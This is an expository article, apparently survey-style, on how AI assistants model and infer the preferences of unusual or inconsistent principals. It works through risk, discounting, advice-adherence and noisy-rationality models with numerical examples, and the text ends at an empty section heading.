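# Robustness of Assistant Policies to Unusual or Inconsistent Principals

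## What a principal is and how an assistance game models one

An AI assistant is a program that acts on someone's behalf, for instance by booking a trip or editing a file. Its principal is the person whose wishes it is meant to serve. Designers usually train an assistant on a limited range of real or simulated principals, then release it to people who may resemble none of them. Some combine familiar traits in ways that were rare or absent in training, such as a traveller who hates both delay and risk. Others make choices that contradict each other. An assistant is robust to such principals if it still serves them well. Researchers study when assistants are robust using game theory, reinforcement-learning experiments (in which a program learns by trial and reward), and both simulated and real users.

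The word "principal" comes from economics, where a principal such as an employer sets incentives so that an agent such as an employee, who has their own desires, will work for the principal's profit. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) argues that conflict between a principal and a machine arises only because the machine lacks information that the principal has, since a designer who could write down the right reward function could simply program it in. AI companies now use the term too. Anthropic counts itself, the operators who build on its software and the end users as principals of its model Claude. The basic theory assumes just one principal, and serving several at once raises additional problems.

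A policy is a rule that specifies what an agent does, or with what probability, in each situation. The principal and the assistant each have one. The principal's behaviour depends on her type, meaning the hidden facts about her that shape it: her goals, her attitudes to risk and delay, her receptivity (how readily she accepts advice, explanations or refusals) and her reliability. A human model is the assistant's or designer's account of how a principal of a given type behaves. For example, if a traveller dreads missing a connection, that dread is part of her type. A human model might predict that a traveller of this type takes the slower train nine times in ten, and that prediction may be false.

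Papers use the term "type" differently. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, uses it to mean only the parameters of the principal's utility function. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) gives the principal two sets of hidden parameters, one for what she values and one for her biases, so two people who want the same thing can still act differently.

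### The assistance game

Two papers supplied the framework. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) starts from the Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step decisions. Each action moves the world to a new state with some probability and earns a reward. The principal has a goal from a finite list, such as a dish to cook or a computer folder to open. The assistant observes the state and her actions but not the goal. The principal's policy is part of the environment and "need not be optimal in any sense". Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues kept the hidden objective but made the human a second player, who can choose actions partly to teach the assistant what she wants. Researchers now call both models assistance games.

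*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which trains an assistant to help build houses in Minecraft, defines an assistance game with a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A^H$ for the human, a set of actions $A^R$ for the assistant (R stands for robot), and a set $\Theta$ of possible reward parameters. One of these parameters, $\theta$, encodes what the principal wants. The game begins with a random draw of the first state and $\theta$ from a known distribution $p(s_1, \theta)$, and only the human sees $\theta$. At each step $t$, both players act and receive the same reward $R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)$, and the world moves to its next state.

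The human policy $\pi_H$ gives the probability of each human action in view of the state and $\theta$. The assistant's policy $\pi_R$ cannot use $\theta$, so it works from the history of states and actions up to that point. Write $r_t$ for the shared reward at step $t$, and $T$ for the last step. The joint return of the two policies is then the expected discounted sum of these rewards:

$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_T\right]$$

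The discount factor $\gamma$, which is between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 at the third step adds 0.81. The expectation averages over all the random quantities, including $\theta$. A type that makes up one per cent of the population contributes one per cent of the weight in $J$, and a type with probability zero contributes nothing, so an assistant can maximize $J$ and still serve a rare principal badly.

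$J$ is defined for a pair of policies, the human's and the assistant's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the best pair can be found by solving a single-agent problem, so a coordinator could compute both policies in advance. They also noted that this solution is hard to use because nobody can program the human to follow the computed policy.

### Best response to one human policy

The usual way around this is to fix the human policy and look for the assistant policy that does best with it. Once $\pi_H$ is fixed, the human is no longer a strategic player, and her next action is random, with probabilities that depend on the state and on $\theta$. The assistant is then the only decision-maker in a world with a hidden variable, so its problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Laidlaw and colleagues credit the general proof of this equivalence to Shah and colleagues.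 Fern and colleagues describe the same idea as a set of ordinary decision problems, one for each possible goal, where the assistant is in one of them but does not know which.

The assistant deals with the hidden variable by keeping a belief $b(\theta)$, a probability for each possible $\theta$, and revising it by Bayes' rule whenever the human acts:

$$b_{\text{new}}(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\,\pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$$

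The assistant uses the human's policy both to predict what she will do next and to interpret what she has just done. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) stresses that how an action changes the assistant's belief depends on her entire policy, including what she would have done had she wanted something else. The solution to the POMDP is a best response, meaning the assistant policy that maximizes $J$ given that particular $\pi_H$, and it is not guaranteed to be optimal for any other human policy.

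Even a coherent principal may have reason to depart from the policy that the assistant expects. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the principal values a paperclip at $\theta$ and a staple at $1-\theta$. She makes two items, and the assistant then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the assistant assumes that she makes only the item she values more. With $\theta = 0.49$, she would make two staples, the assistant would make 90 more, and the total would be worth 46.92. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 0.02 less, but the assistant infers that she is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. Making one of each is her best response to this assistant whenever $\theta$ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, even though the assistant was built for a principal who straightforwardly demonstrates her preference.

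The mismatch helps here, and a general result supports this. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) compares two ways an assistant's model of the human can be wrong. A literal human acts without regard to what the assistant will learn, and the literal assistant is the best response to her. The pedagogic human is the best response to the literal assistant, and the pedagogic assistant is the best response to the pedagogic human. In any game with a shared payoff, a literal assistant with a pedagogic human does at least as well as a pedagogic assistant with a literal human. This is because the literal assistant does at least as well with the pedagogic human, who is by definition its best partner, as with the literal one, and no assistant does better with the literal human than the literal assistant. For a designer unsure which of the two humans the assistant will face, wrongly assuming a literal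 human is therefore safer than wrongly assuming a pedagogic one.

In less tidy cases, mismatch often does harm. Hadfield-Menell tested mismatch on a row of four slot machines with different, unknown odds. The principal suggests a machine, the assistant decides which one to play, and only the principal sees the payout. He trained an assistant for each of six human policies, then paired every assistant with every policy. One policy picks the machine with the best record so far, with an occasional random try. Compared with no help, the assistant trained for this policy raised its reward by 2.13, while one trained for people who already know the best machine lowered it by 3.95, presumably because it treated early guesses as settled knowledge. Of the 30 mismatched pairings, 16 left the principal worse off than she would have been alone. Five of these involve a near-optimal learner whom even the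 matching assistant slightly hurt, so the other eleven are better evidence that mismatch does harm.

Language-model assistants can show the same gap. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), an assistant earned more reward with the simulated user it had trained against, but in a study with real people it won only 50.6 per cent of comparisons with its untrained version.

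A designer can widen the guarantee by treating the human policy as partly unknown. *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs* (Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski, 2022) shows that helping a human of limited rationality reduces to a POMDP in which the human's own workings are hidden variables to learn. The assistant's policy is then a best response to a family of humans, weighted by how likely the designer thought each one, but somebody still has to choose the family. Fern and colleagues saw this difficulty early. Their assistant would meet "a variety of initially unknown agents", and they started it off with the assumption that people are close to rational. The simplified model for which they proved their strongest guarantees goes further by assuming that the principal is competent without help and always accepts useful help, which excludes reckless or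 unreceptive people.

### The unusual principal: a traveller's choice

An unusual principal has traits that are each intelligible but that rarely or never appeared together in training. Some $\theta$ explains her choices well, but $p(\theta)$, the share of such people in the training population, is tiny or zero.

A traveller can reach a city by two routes. The sure trip takes 6 hours. The risky trip takes 3 hours with probability 0.8 and 12 hours otherwise, so it averages $0.8 \times 3 + 0.2 \times 12 = 4.8$ hours. If it takes 12 hours, she misses a connection. Each hour of travel carries a penalty of $w_t$, and a missed connection carries a penalty of $w_r$. The expected penalty is $6w_t$ for the sure trip and $4.8w_t + 0.2w_r$ for the risky one. A high $w_t$ represents impatience and a high $w_r$ represents caution. Both are rough approximations, because formal trait models separate a person's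 attitude to chance or delay from her dislike of a particular outcome.

| Type | $w_t$ | $w_r$ | Cost of sure trip | Cost of risky trip | Better trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: patient, cautious | 1 | 40 | 6 | 12.8 | Sure |
| B: impatient, bold | 3 | 5 | 18 | 15.4 | Risky |
| C: impatient, cautious | 3 | 40 | 18 | 22.4 | Sure |

Suppose the training population is half A and half B. An assistant could learn to book the risky trip for impatient people and the sure trip for everyone else. It could equally learn to book the sure trip for cautious people and the risky trip for everyone else. Which rule it learns is an accident of training. Both rules book the right trip for every A and B, at an average cost of 10.7, so you can't tell from the assistant's score which one it learned, even with more travellers of these types. Of the three types, only C gets a different trip under each rule.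 The first rule sends her on the risky trip, at a cost of 22.4, and the second sends her on the sure trip, at a cost of 18.

The second rule is also wrong. By the two cost formulas, the sure trip is better exactly when $w_r$ is more than six times $w_t$. A traveller as cautious as C but far more impatient, with $w_t = 8$, should therefore take the risky trip, which has a cost of 46.4 against 48 for the sure trip. The right choice depends on the ratio of the two weights, but A and B differ so much in both that an assistant can choose correctly for them without learning this.

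An assistant that reasons explicitly about $\theta$ does better, within limits. Suppose it knows that the traveller is impatient ($w_t = 3$) but not whether she is B or C. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an assistant that can learn nothing more about $\theta$ should act as if the average $\theta$ under its belief were the true one. The assistant should therefore book the sure trip once the average $w_r$ passes 18, which happens when the probability it assigns to C passes about 37 per cent.

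Now suppose that, in the human model, travellers who choose for themselves pick their better trip nine times in ten. If the assistant starts with a 10 per cent probability that the traveller is C, seeing her take the sure trip once raises it to 50 per cent, and the assistant switches. If it starts at 1 per cent, one such choice raises the probability only to 8 per cent and a second raises it to 45 per cent, so she has to take the sure trip twice before the assistant switches. If it starts at zero, the probability stays at zero however many sure trips she takes, because Bayes' rule multiplies the starting probability.

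### The inconsistent principal

An inconsistent principal makes choices that no single stable set of preferences can explain. Suppose a traveller chooses between the same two trips on Monday and Thursday, with the same connection at stake, and takes the sure trip on Monday and the risky one on Thursday. Unless she is exactly indifferent, Monday's choice requires $w_r > 6w_t$ and Thursday's requires $w_r < 6w_t$, so no pair of weights fits both days. Adding type C to the training population would have fixed the earlier failure, but it doesn't help here because the human model still assumes that people pick the better trip by fixed weights, and she does not.

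How the assistant should respond depends on why she switched. If one choice was a slip, the two days cancel out under the nine-in-ten model and leave the assistant's belief where it began. If her preferences changed in between, Thursday's choice should count for more. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) allows for such change by giving the principal a possibly different $\theta$ in every round, though the sequence must be fixed before play begins and so cannot depend on what the assistant does. A third possibility is bias. She may, for example, have overestimated the danger on Monday because a friend had just been stranded. In that case her weights never changed, and copying Monday's choice would serve her badly.

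A principal's choices may also seem contradictory because the assistant's description of the options leaves something out. Hadfield-Menell describes a coffee drinker who usually orders rich drinks but sometimes picks a light one to stay within a weekly calorie budget. A coffee-making robot whose model omits the budget treats the light orders as mistakes. It gradually learns to "correct" them until it serves only rich drinks, which defeats her attempt to manage her weight. If the model includes the budget, the same orders are consistent. The traveller could also have had an ordinary reason to switch, such as a Thursday meeting that made an early arrival worth more. An assistant that booked by its old estimate of her weights would then overrule a sensible choice.

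## Modelling risk tolerance, patience, receptivity and consistency

The traveller's two weights describe her attitudes to delay and risk only roughly, and they leave out how readily she takes advice and how consistently she chooses. Economists, psychologists and roboticists have a standard formula for each of these four traits. But each formula does not fit some recognizable kind of person, and an assistant that relies on it will misjudge that person.

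### Risk tolerance

Someone who cares only about the average outcome is risk-neutral. The oldest way to model other attitudes to risk is expected utility theory, in which a person maximizes the average of a utility $u(x)$ instead of the average of the outcome $x$. If $u$ flattens out as $x$ grows, each further gain matters less to her, which makes her risk-averse.

*When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a choice between 100 dollars for certain and an 80 per cent chance of 130 dollars. The gamble is worth 104 dollars on average, so a risk-neutral person takes it. A risk-averse person with utility $u(x) = \sqrt{x}$ takes the 100 dollars, because its utility is 10 and the gamble's is only $0.8 \times 11.4 = 9.1$. A risk-seeking person with $u(x) = x^2$ would take the gamble even if the chance of winning fell to 60 per cent and its average value to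 78 dollars.

*Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) reviews two well-documented failures of curved utility. First, a curve that explains slight caution over moderate sums implies absurd caution over large ones, a result known as Rabin's calibration theorem. Second, curved utility cannot explain the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Most people prefer to draw from the urn with the known mix when a red ball pays 10 dollars, and also when a black ball does. No utility for 10 dollars explains both choices, because the first implies that they think the unknown urn has fewer than 50 red balls and the second implies that they think it has more. People seem to dislike unknown odds as well as risk.

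Singh and colleagues therefore use coherent risk measures, which come from finance. A risk measure $\rho$ turns an uncertain cost $Z$ into a single number, and it is coherent if it satisfies four axioms:

- If $Z$ costs no more than $Z'$ whatever happens, then $\rho(Z) \le \rho(Z')$.
- Adding a certain cost $a$ adds exactly $a$ to the risk.
- Multiplying the cost by a positive number multiplies the risk by the same number.
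- The risk of two costs together is at most the sum of their separate risks, so diversifying never hurts.

The best-known example is conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, the average cost over the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes. The traveller's risky trip lasts 3 hours with probability 0.8 and 12 hours otherwise. If cost is measured only in hours, then with $\alpha = 1$ she averages over all outcomes and gets 4.8 hours, which is less than the 6 hours of the sure trip. With $\alpha = 0.4$, half of the outcomes she considers are 12-hour trips, and the average is 7.5 hours. With $\alpha = 0.2$, she considers only the 12-hour trips. She prefers the sure trip whenever $\alpha$ is below 0.6.

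Every coherent risk measure also equals the highest expected cost over some set of probability distributions. The traveller with $\alpha = 0.4$ behaves as if the chance of the long trip might be as high as 0.5 instead of 0.2, and $0.5 \times 12 + 0.5 \times 3$ is again 7.5. The same model can therefore represent either a dislike of risk or distrust of the stated odds.

Singh and colleagues fitted this model to ten people using a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals and attitudes from behaviour. Each person drove a simulated car behind a leader that chose one of four manoeuvres at random every 1.5 seconds, and tried to stay close without colliding. The researchers fitted the model to one minute of driving and tested it on another. The drivers ranged from risk-neutral to highly risk-averse. One kept about six car lengths back and, according to the fitted model, acted as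 if the probability that the leader would brake was between 0.5 and 0.85, when it was really 0.3. The model's error in predicting the distance between the cars was 22 per cent lower than a risk-neutral model's for this driver, but only 2.6 per cent lower for a driver who kept about three car lengths back, as one would expect if the second driver was close to risk-neutral.

Singh and colleagues argue that different goals could not have produced the gain for the cautious driver, because the two models inferred very similar costs. Most of the weights barely changed, but the weight on staying behind the leader roughly doubled, so different goals may explain part of the gain. The fitted model also predicted too much braking when the cars were far apart, which they attribute to overfitting on a small amount of data.

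CVaR is never lower than the average cost, so no value of $\alpha$ describes a reckless person who accepts bad odds. The third axiom also rules out anyone who gambles with small sums but not with large ones. Kwon and colleagues use a more flexible model, cumulative prospect theory, which distorts both outcomes and probabilities. A gain $R$ is valued at $R^a$ and a loss of the same size at $-\lambda R^b$, where $\lambda$ above 1 makes losses count for more. The model also overweights small probabilities and underweights large ones. It can describe both cautious and reckless people, but Kwon and colleagues warn that its extra parameters can make it overfit when data are scarce.

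Calling the cautious choice "suboptimal" because it earns less on average is fair only if the person wants to maximise average earnings. She may instead value certainty, or she may have misjudged the odds. In a survey by Kwon and colleagues, 30 people imagined driving a rental car towards a yellow light. They would be fined for running a red light and for returning the car late. Most said they would stop even when the chance of a red light was 5 per cent and accelerating had the higher expected reward. They said so even when told the odds, so not knowing them cannot fully explain the choice.

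### Patience

The usual model of patience is the exponential discounting in the return $J$, where a reward $t$ steps away has weight $\gamma^t$. A patient person has a $\gamma$ close to 1. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) reports that extensive behavioural research favours hyperbolic discounting, in which the weight is $1/(1+kt)$ and a larger $k$ means less patience. Hyperbolic weights fall steeply at first and then level off.

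The difference between exponential and hyperbolic discounting shows when a person chooses between 50 now and 100 in two days, and then between 50 in ten days and 100 in twelve. The table gives the present value of each option for two exponential discounters and one hyperbolic discounter.

| Discounting, per day | 50 now | 100 in 2 days | 50 in 10 days | 100 in 12 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, $\gamma = 0.8$ | 50 | 64 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
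| Exponential, $\gamma = 0.6$ | 50 | 36 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Hyperbolic, $k = 1$ | 50 | 33.3 | 4.5 | 7.7 |

The exponential discounters either wait both times or take the 50 both times, because only the two-day gap matters to them. The hyperbolic discounter takes 50 now, but when both rewards are far off, she plans to wait for the 100. If someone asks her again on the tenth day, she takes the 50 because it is now immediate. Skalse and Abate cite a proof, going back to Strotz in 1955, that exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such a reversal.

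They illustrate the problem with a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of $-1$, exercising a step later has a reward of $-16$, and the benefit a step after that is worth $30$. With $k = 1$, the whole plan is worth $-1 - 16/2 + 30/3 = 1$ at the start, so the person buys the membership. Once she has it, exercising is worth $-16 + 30/2 = -1$, so she goes home. Judged from the start, buying the membership and then going home is worth $-1$, the worst of the three possible results. An assistant that wants to help her has to decide whether to follow her preference when she bought the membership or her later preference to go home, and the discount function doesn't determine which.

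A simpler formula, quasi-hyperbolic discounting, produces similar reversals. *Temptation* (2024) traces it to the economist David Laibson. A reward has weight 1 now and $b\delta^t$ at any later time $t$. With $b = 0.6$ and $\delta = 0.9$ per day, 100 in two days is worth 48.6, just less than 50 now. For the distant pair, $b$ applies to both rewards and cancels, so she prefers to wait. A value of $b$ below 1 represents present bias, though some people may have a value above 1. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026) shows that a discount factor that varies at random from one date to the next can also account for such reversals, so a reversal does not prove present bias.

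Apparent impatience can also be a sensible response to circumstances. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) derives a single rule for when to collect a growing reward, which is to wait while its growth rate exceeds the discount rate and collect when the two become equal. The discount rate may include the hazard that the reward will disappear. The paper shows that hyperbolic discounting can arise from hazards and the structure of rewards, without any fixed impatience.

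This can happen when a person is uncertain about the hazard. Suppose a reward may vanish at some constant rate, and her belief about that rate is an exponential distribution with mean $k$. Her probability that the reward will still be there after time $t$ is then exactly $1/(1+kt)$. She makes the same choices as the hyperbolic discounter in the table, but behaves differently on the tenth day. Because the offer has survived for ten days, she infers that the hazard is probably low. Her probability that it will survive two more days is now 11/13, so 100 in two days is worth 84.6 to her and she keeps waiting. An assistant that took her for a hyperbolic discounter would wrongly expect her to give in.

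A model may also need more than one discount rate for the same person. People often discount losses less steeply than gains, and many prefer to get an unpleasant thing over with. Tannira and Bettencourt explain both patterns by dread, which makes waiting for a loss unpleasant in addition to the loss itself. If a person discounts at 5 per cent per unit of time and dread adds 2.5 per cent of the loss per unit of time, her discount rate for losses at short delays is only 2.5 per cent. If dread adds 7.5 per cent, delay makes the loss worse, so she takes it at once. She could be impatient for a refund and equally impatient to pay a bill. Tannira and Bettencourt also note that measured discount rates predict behaviour poorly outside the laboratory. An assistant therefore has little reason to apply a $k$ estimated in one setting to another.

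### Receptivity

The simplest model of receptivity is a probability $p$ that the principal follows a piece of advice. When she doesn't, she does what she would have done without it. This is enough to change what an assistant should advise. Suppose a shortcut pays 10 if she follows the next piece of advice along the way and $-20$ if she doesn't, while a safe route pays 5. The shortcut is worth

$$10p - 20(1-p) = 30p - 20,$$

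which exceeds 5 only if $p$ is above 5/6. For someone who always follows advice the shortcut is clearly better, but someone who follows it four times in five should hear about the safe route.

In this example, overestimating $p$ hurts her more than underestimating it. If the assistant believes $p$ is 0.9 when it is really 0.6, it recommends a shortcut worth $-2$, and she loses 7 compared with the safe route. If it believes $p$ is 0.6 when it is really 0.9, it recommends the safe route, and she loses only 2 compared with the shortcut.

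Dieckow and Murena (2026), in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, presented a general version of this point at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents. They showed that the optimal policy for a task is generally not the best advice. In their example, going left pays 0.5. Going right leads to another choice, where right pays 1 and left pays $-1$. An inexperienced user goes left and gets 0.5, but if she ever reached the second choice she would pick at random. An assistant that always suggests the optimal move, right, gives her an expected return of

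$$\frac{1-p}{2} + p^2.$$

For $p$ between 0 and 1/2 this is lower than 0.5, so she would do better with no assistant. If the assistant knows $p$ and what she does when she ignores its advice, it can choose advice that never leaves her worse off than she would be alone. Dieckow and Murena also tested assistants on a grid navigation task, using only simulated users. Performance suffered most when the assistant greatly overestimated how often the user accepts advice. When $p$ was 0.3 or lower, an assistant that had to learn about the user from her responses did as well as one that knew her from the start.

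The harm can be much larger. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, describe the person's actual behaviour as a mixture of the advised policy and her usual one:

$$\pi_{\text{actual}} = p\,\pi_{\text{advised}} + (1-p)\,\pi_{\text{usual}}$$

In one of Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's examples, her usual policy earns 0.5 and the advised policy would earn 0.55 if she always followed it. If she follows it 90 per cent of the time, she earns only 0.455, because the advice leads her into situations she normally avoids, such as prescribing an unfamiliar treatment, where her own habits work badly. They proved that for any adherence rate $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, and any amount, there is a task in which advice that ignores partial adherence reduces her earnings by more than that amount.

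They also found that the best advice for a person who follows each recommendation with an independent probability $p$ remains optimal in the worst case for a person who follows advice at least that often but ignores it at the most damaging moments. An assistant that knows only a lower limit on a person's receptivity can therefore use the same calculation. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) adds the option of saying nothing, and its assistant learns both how often the person follows advice and when advice is worth giving.

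But the independence assumption matters. Suppose half of all principals always follow advice and half never do. The average $p$ is 0.5, far below 5/6, yet recommending the shortcut is harmless. Principals who would ignore the second piece of advice also ignore the first, so the recommendation doesn't affect whether they take the shortcut. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet leave open whether their result extends to random adherence that persists over time in this way.

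People also follow advice partially. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven products, then showed each of them either an aggressive or a conservative AI recommendation. Of these employees, 81 per cent revised their portfolios, and 95 per cent of those moved towards the recommendation, covering about half the distance. About 37 per cent of the difference between the two recommendations appeared in the final portfolios. A yes-or-no model with $p = 0.37$ would match that average, but it would wrongly predict that most people change nothing and the rest adopt the recommendation in full. A short explanation of the recommendation made no detectable difference. In a task like the shortcut, partly following the advice could be worse than either following it fully or ignoring it.

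Low receptivity is a problem only if the advice is good. *When not to help* (2025) assumes that following the advice always leads to a correct decision. But when an AI wrongly recommended against good treatment plans in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), the share of participants' choices that went to such plans fell from 15.5 to 4.1 per cent. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a field experiment in which merchants overrode a decision tool 71 per cent of the time, reducing profitability by 5.8 per cent on average. For products whose sales were still growing, though, the merchants' changes raised profitability, perhaps because they knew things that were not yet in the tool's data. A low $p$ may therefore reflect stubbornness or superior knowledge, and it is impossible to tell which from $p$ alone.

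### Consistency

Nobody chooses exactly as a formula for risk or patience predicts, so a human model also needs an account of the deviations. The standard one is the noisily rational model, also called Boltzmann rationality. If $Q(a)$ is the value of option $a$ to the person, she chooses it with probability

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(a')}}.$$

A traveller with $\beta = 0$ chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows she chooses the best option more reliably. This model makes large mistakes rarer than small ones, unlike a model in which everyone picks the better trip 90 per cent of the time. When $\beta$ is 0.845, the impatient, bold traveller B, for whom the two trips differ by 2.6 penalty points, picks the better one 90 per cent of the time. The impatient, cautious traveller C, for whom they differ by 4.4 points, picks the better one 98 per cent of the time. B's choices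 on two separate days would differ 18 per cent of the time, even though B's weights never change.

Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, derives the formula from a few axioms about how an agent should choose. The central axiom is that the relative probability of two options must not depend on which other options are available. This assumption fails when some options are near-copies of each other. Pitis imagines eleven equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. The formula gives the ten paraphrases together 91 per cent of the probability and the distinct response 9 per cent, although a person who sees only two real alternatives would presumably choose each about half the time. The nested logit model, from economics, remedies this by grouping similar options before assigning probabilities.

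Pitis also points out that choices reveal only the product of $\beta$ and the scale of $Q$. Doubling every value and halving $\beta$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Choices alone therefore can't distinguish a person who cares a great deal but chooses carelessly from one who cares half as much but chooses twice as precisely.

#### Systematic bias

A more serious limit of the noisily rational model is that it never makes a worse option more likely than a better one. Kwon and colleagues tested this with people who stacked cups alongside a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points for certain, while an unstable one earned 105 points but collapsed 80 per cent of the time, so it was worth 21 points on average. If people care only about points, the model predicts that they will build the stable tower at most half the time, whatever $\beta$ is. The ten participants in a laboratory study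 built it in 75 per cent of trials. The robot repeatedly reached for the wrong cup when it used the noisily rational model. When it used prospect theory to model people instead, it got in the way less and the team finished sooner.

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) reports that in some environments the noisily rational model predicts people no better than random guessing, because their errors are systematic. It proposes a probability distribution over whole policies instead of single courses of action, so an assistant can learn a particular person's habitual mistakes. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) makes a smaller change by letting $\beta$ vary with the situation. This can represent someone who chooses well at home and badly in traffic, but it still cannot represent someone who usually picks the worse option unless $\beta$ can be negative.

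Another approach is to model each bias directly. *Human irrationality* (2021) starts from the equation that a perfectly rational planner would solve and alters one part at a time. A lower discount factor produces short-sightedness, distorted beliefs about the results of actions produce optimism or an illusion of control, and a distorted reward produces loss aversion. The modeller can vary the strength of each change. A person with a bias that the modeller left out will still look merely noisy. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that adding more biases would not be enough, and that models must also represent the reasons people act on.

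#### Preferences that cannot rank every pair

Some people look inconsistent without making any mistake. The models so far assume complete preferences, meaning that a person can rank any two options or is exactly indifferent between them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) drops this assumption. It gives the person two utilities, $u_1$ and $u_2$, which she cannot always trade off against each other. She prefers an option that is better on both, but cannot compare two options when each is better on one.

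The proof concerns what happens when someone forces her to choose anyway. Benavoli and colleagues assume that she combines the two utilities into $q u_1 + (1-q) u_2$ and takes the higher total. The weight $q$ has a stable average $t$, but she draws it afresh for each choice from a bell-shaped distribution with a small spread $\tau$. Write $d_1$ and $d_2$ for the differences between options $x$ and $y$ on the two utilities. The difference in the totals is then $q d_1 + (1-q) d_2$, which has an average of $t d_1 + (1-t) d_2$ and a spread of $\tau |d_1 - d_2|$. The probability that she chooses $x$ is therefore approximately

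$$P(x \text{ over } y) \approx \Phi\left(\frac{t d_1 + (1-t) d_2}{\tau\,|d_1 - d_2|}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This has the same form as a standard model of a person with a single utility who makes random errors, except that the size of the errors depends on the pair of options. An assistant that sees only her choices will therefore take her for someone of limited rationality, although both of her utilities are stable and she never picks an option that is worse on both.

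A principal is choosing between two holidays. One scores 8 for rest and 3 for adventure, and the other scores 4 and 6, so $d_1 = 4$ and $d_2 = -3$. If the weight she gives rest averages 0.5 with a spread of 0.1, she picks the restful holiday about 76 per cent of the time, and her choices on two separate occasions differ about 36 per cent of the time. She would always choose a third holiday that scores 9 and 8 over either of these because it is better for both rest and adventure. Her choices are inconsistent only when she has to trade one against the other.

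The result depends on the weight $q$ varying from one choice to the next. If she used the same $q$ every time, her choices would fit a single utility, and an assistant would see nothing odd. Benavoli and colleagues mention other ways of settling such conflicts that also look like error. Earlier work on choice supports the idea that people use a partly random rule when their preferences don't decide between the options.

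The person with two utilities is easily confused with someone who cannot tell two similar options apart, whom Benavoli and colleagues model separately. The second person will also choose inconsistently if forced, but a mistake matters little to her because the options are nearly equal in value. The choice may matter a great deal to the person with two utilities, because the holidays differ by 4 points on one scale and 3 on the other. Making the restful holiday slightly better on both scales would not settle her choice, though it would if she valued the two holidays exactly equally.

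Benavoli and colleagues criticise the data that developers use to train language models, which usually come from people who must pick one of two answers. In such data, a conflict between two values looks like noise. If people can say that they cannot compare the answers, an assistant can learn both utilities. But two utilities are harder to estimate than one, so the assistant will more often be uncertain about what the person wants.

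## Inferring what an inconsistent principal wants

An assistant sees a principal's choices but not the goals, beliefs and biases behind them. It infers these using its human model and Bayes' rule. It starts with a prior probability for each kind of person it considers, and each choice shifts probability towards the kinds most likely, under the model, to make that choice.

One choice can fit several explanations. Suppose an airline offers a passenger either 50 dollars now or a claim that pays 100 dollars in two days with 90 per cent probability and otherwise pays nothing. The claim is worth 90 dollars on average, but she takes the 50. At least three kinds of people would do this:

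- An impatient person, who discounts hyperbolically with $k = 1$, divides the claim's average value by three because of the delay.
- A cautious person judges the claim by the worst seventh of its outcomes, 70 per cent of which pay nothing.
- A misinformed person wrongly believes that such claims pay out only 30 per cent of the time.

All three value the claim at 30 dollars. Suppose the assistant also considers a fourth person, who is patient, risk-neutral and well informed, and gives each of the four a prior of 25 per cent. If they all choose in a noisily rational way with $\beta = 0.1$, each of the first three takes the 50 dollars with probability 0.88, and the fourth with probability 0.02. After the principal takes the 50 dollars once, the probability that she is the fourth person falls below 1 per cent, and the probability of each of the others rises to 33 per cent. A hundred more such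 choices would not separate those three, because all three are equally likely to make them under the human model.

The right help is different for each of them. The impatient passenger needs quick cash, the cautious one needs a guarantee and the misinformed one needs the facts. Other offers would show which of them she is:

| Passenger | 90 per cent chance of 100 today, or 50 today | Certain 100 in two days, or 50 today | Original offer, once she knows the odds |
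|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient | Gambles | Takes 50 | Takes 50 |
| Cautious | Takes 50 | Waits | Takes 50 |
| Misinformed | Takes 50 | Waits | Waits |

Only the last column distinguishes the cautious passenger from the misinformed one, because judging a gamble by its worst outcomes is equivalent to distrusting its odds. The table also assumes that each passenger differs from the well-informed one in only one way. Someone who is slightly impatient, slightly cautious and slightly misinformed would be harder to identify.

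### False beliefs and temptation

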